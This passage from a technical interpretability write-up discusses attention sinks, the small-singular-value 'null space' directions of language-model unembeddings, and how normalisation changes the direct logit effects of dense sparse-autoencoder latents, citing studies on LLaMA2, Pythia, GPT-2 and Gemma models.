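Some nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these may represent the signal that marks a token, usually the first, as an attention sink.

The idea comes from Cancedda, who studied the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA2 and called them "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector to the residual stream of the first token, almost entirely in the dark directions. Later attention heads use this vector to locate the attention sink. Dark directions suit this role because heads copy content from the tokens they attend to, and content in these directions has very little effect on the next prediction.

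Cancedda removed the dark components from the residual stream on 405 short texts, and the model's predictions became much worse. Cancedda also tried swapping these components between texts at the same position. The first token was the same in every text, so swapping did not change it, and the sharp damage caused by removing the last 5 percent of directions disappeared. The damage returned when Cancedda removed the components from the first token alone. The dark directions thus seemed to matter mainly because of the sink. When the sink failed, the model often produced repetitive text, perhaps because heads with nowhere to put spare attention copied too much from other tokens.

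A sink signal does not explain the dense latents at layer 25 well. No attention head comes after that layer, so nothing could use the signal. In LLaMA2 13B, the last few layers erase the vector and replace it with an ordinary prediction. Sinks are also rare. Cancedda found other tokens that attracted a lot of attention and had unusually large dark components, but they made up only 3 percent of the cases examined. A dense latent is active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so a sink signal would better explain a sparse nullspace latent, or one in an earlier layer.

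Attention sinks can also persist without unusually long vectors. In GPT-2 models with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector grows to about 3,600. In the version that Baroni and colleagues made without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500, like that of other tokens. Yet 45 percent of heads in that version still gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention, compared with 55 percent with LayerNorm.

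A simpler explanation for the inactive latents is that their signals are too small to change the vector's length noticeably. Measuring the average size of each component, and checking whether it is largest on tokens that attract attention, would distinguish this explanation from the sink hypothesis.

### A null space that is not quite null

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The smallest 5 percent of directions in these models affected predictions through more than length alone, contrary to what the name "null space" suggests.

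A singular value gives every token equal weight, but a prediction depends mainly on a few plausible tokens. Suppose one unit along direction A raises the logit of "cup" by 0.5, lowers that of "glass" by 0.5 and leaves all others unchanged. One unit along direction B raises half of a 50,000-token vocabulary by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. The size of the logit change is √0.5 (about 0.7) for A and √500 (about 22) for B. But after "She poured the milk into the", A multiplies the odds of "cup" against "glass" by exp(1), about 2.7, while B multiplies them by at most exp(0.2), about 1.2.

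To test this, Xu used 1,024 passages of web text and replaced the final vector's component in the smallest 5 percent of directions with its average. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random subspaces of the same dimension. Xu kept the normalisation divisor fixed, so the vector's length could not affect the results. In every model, the changes in the smallest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

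These averages depend heavily on a minority of passages. The smallest directions changed the prediction more than the random ones in only 47 to 68 percent of passages, and a tenth of the passages accounted for most of the extra loss. One would expect this if the directions matter mostly when the leading candidates are close. The result also held when Xu let the divisor change as it does in a normal run.

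Xu's result does not contradict the studies of entropy neurons, partly because researchers draw the boundary of the null space in very different places.

| Study | Model | Directions included | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 2,304 | 0.4% |
| Stolfo and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B | 40 of 4,096 | 1.0% |
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 12 of 768 | 1.6% |
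| Tighidet and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 96 of 4,096 | 2.3% |
| Cancedda | LLaMA2 13B | 256 of 5,120 | 5% |
| Xu | Llama-3.1-8B | about 205 of 4,096 | 5% |

Relative to the size of the model, Xu's band is more than ten times as wide as the one Sun and colleagues used, so the last ten directions could still have almost no direct effect. A direction can also act mainly through the normalisation even if its direct effect is larger than that of a random direction of the same length, provided the model puts a very large component along it.

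Still, the finding weakens the claim that a signal in these directions does not change the ranking of tokens. It may also explain why latent 14325 still had some effect when Sun and colleagues froze the RMSNorm divisor, and why the Pythia entropy neurons acted mostly through the logits. Xu did not test Gemma models, so for Gemma 2 2B this is only a possibility.

### What direct logit effects leave out

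The direct logit effect treats the divisor r as fixed, so it misses the part of a latent's effect that goes through vector length. Differentiating the logit of token t with respect to the latent's activation f, with r free to change, gives

dℓ(t)/df = (γ ⊙ u(t)) · d / r − ℓ(t) (x · d) / ‖x‖²

The first term is the direct logit effect per unit of activation. The second comes from the change in r. It moves every logit toward zero, in proportion to the logit's size, if the latent's decoder direction d has a positive dot product with x, and away from zero if the dot product is negative. For x = (2, 0, 0, 3.46) and d = (0, 0, 0, 1), the first term is zero for both tokens, so a researcher who looked only at direct effects would conclude that this latent does nothing. The second term is −1 × 3.46 / 16, or −0.22, for the first token and zero for the second.

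The error can also be large for ordinary components. Baroni and colleagues calculated the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct token, first with the divisor fixed and then with it recomputed after removing the head's output. On average, the two results differed by 49 percent of the size of the recomputed effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent. Some of this difference may be a shift that all tokens share, which would not affect the probabilities. In the model without LayerNorm, the difference was zero, as the formula implies.

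Lists of promoted tokens are especially likely to mislead for dense latents, because many of these latents at layer 25 read from the null space. The lists work well for alphabet latents, but the list for latent 14325 shows only under-trained tokens. A researcher could easily dismiss that latent as noise, although it has a large effect on confidence. Checking for such an effect at the last layer takes little compute. One can subtract the latent's contribution from the residual stream, apply the normalisation and unembedding again, and compare the logits and entropy with their original values. Repeating the calculation with r frozen shows how much of the change comes from the residual stream's length.
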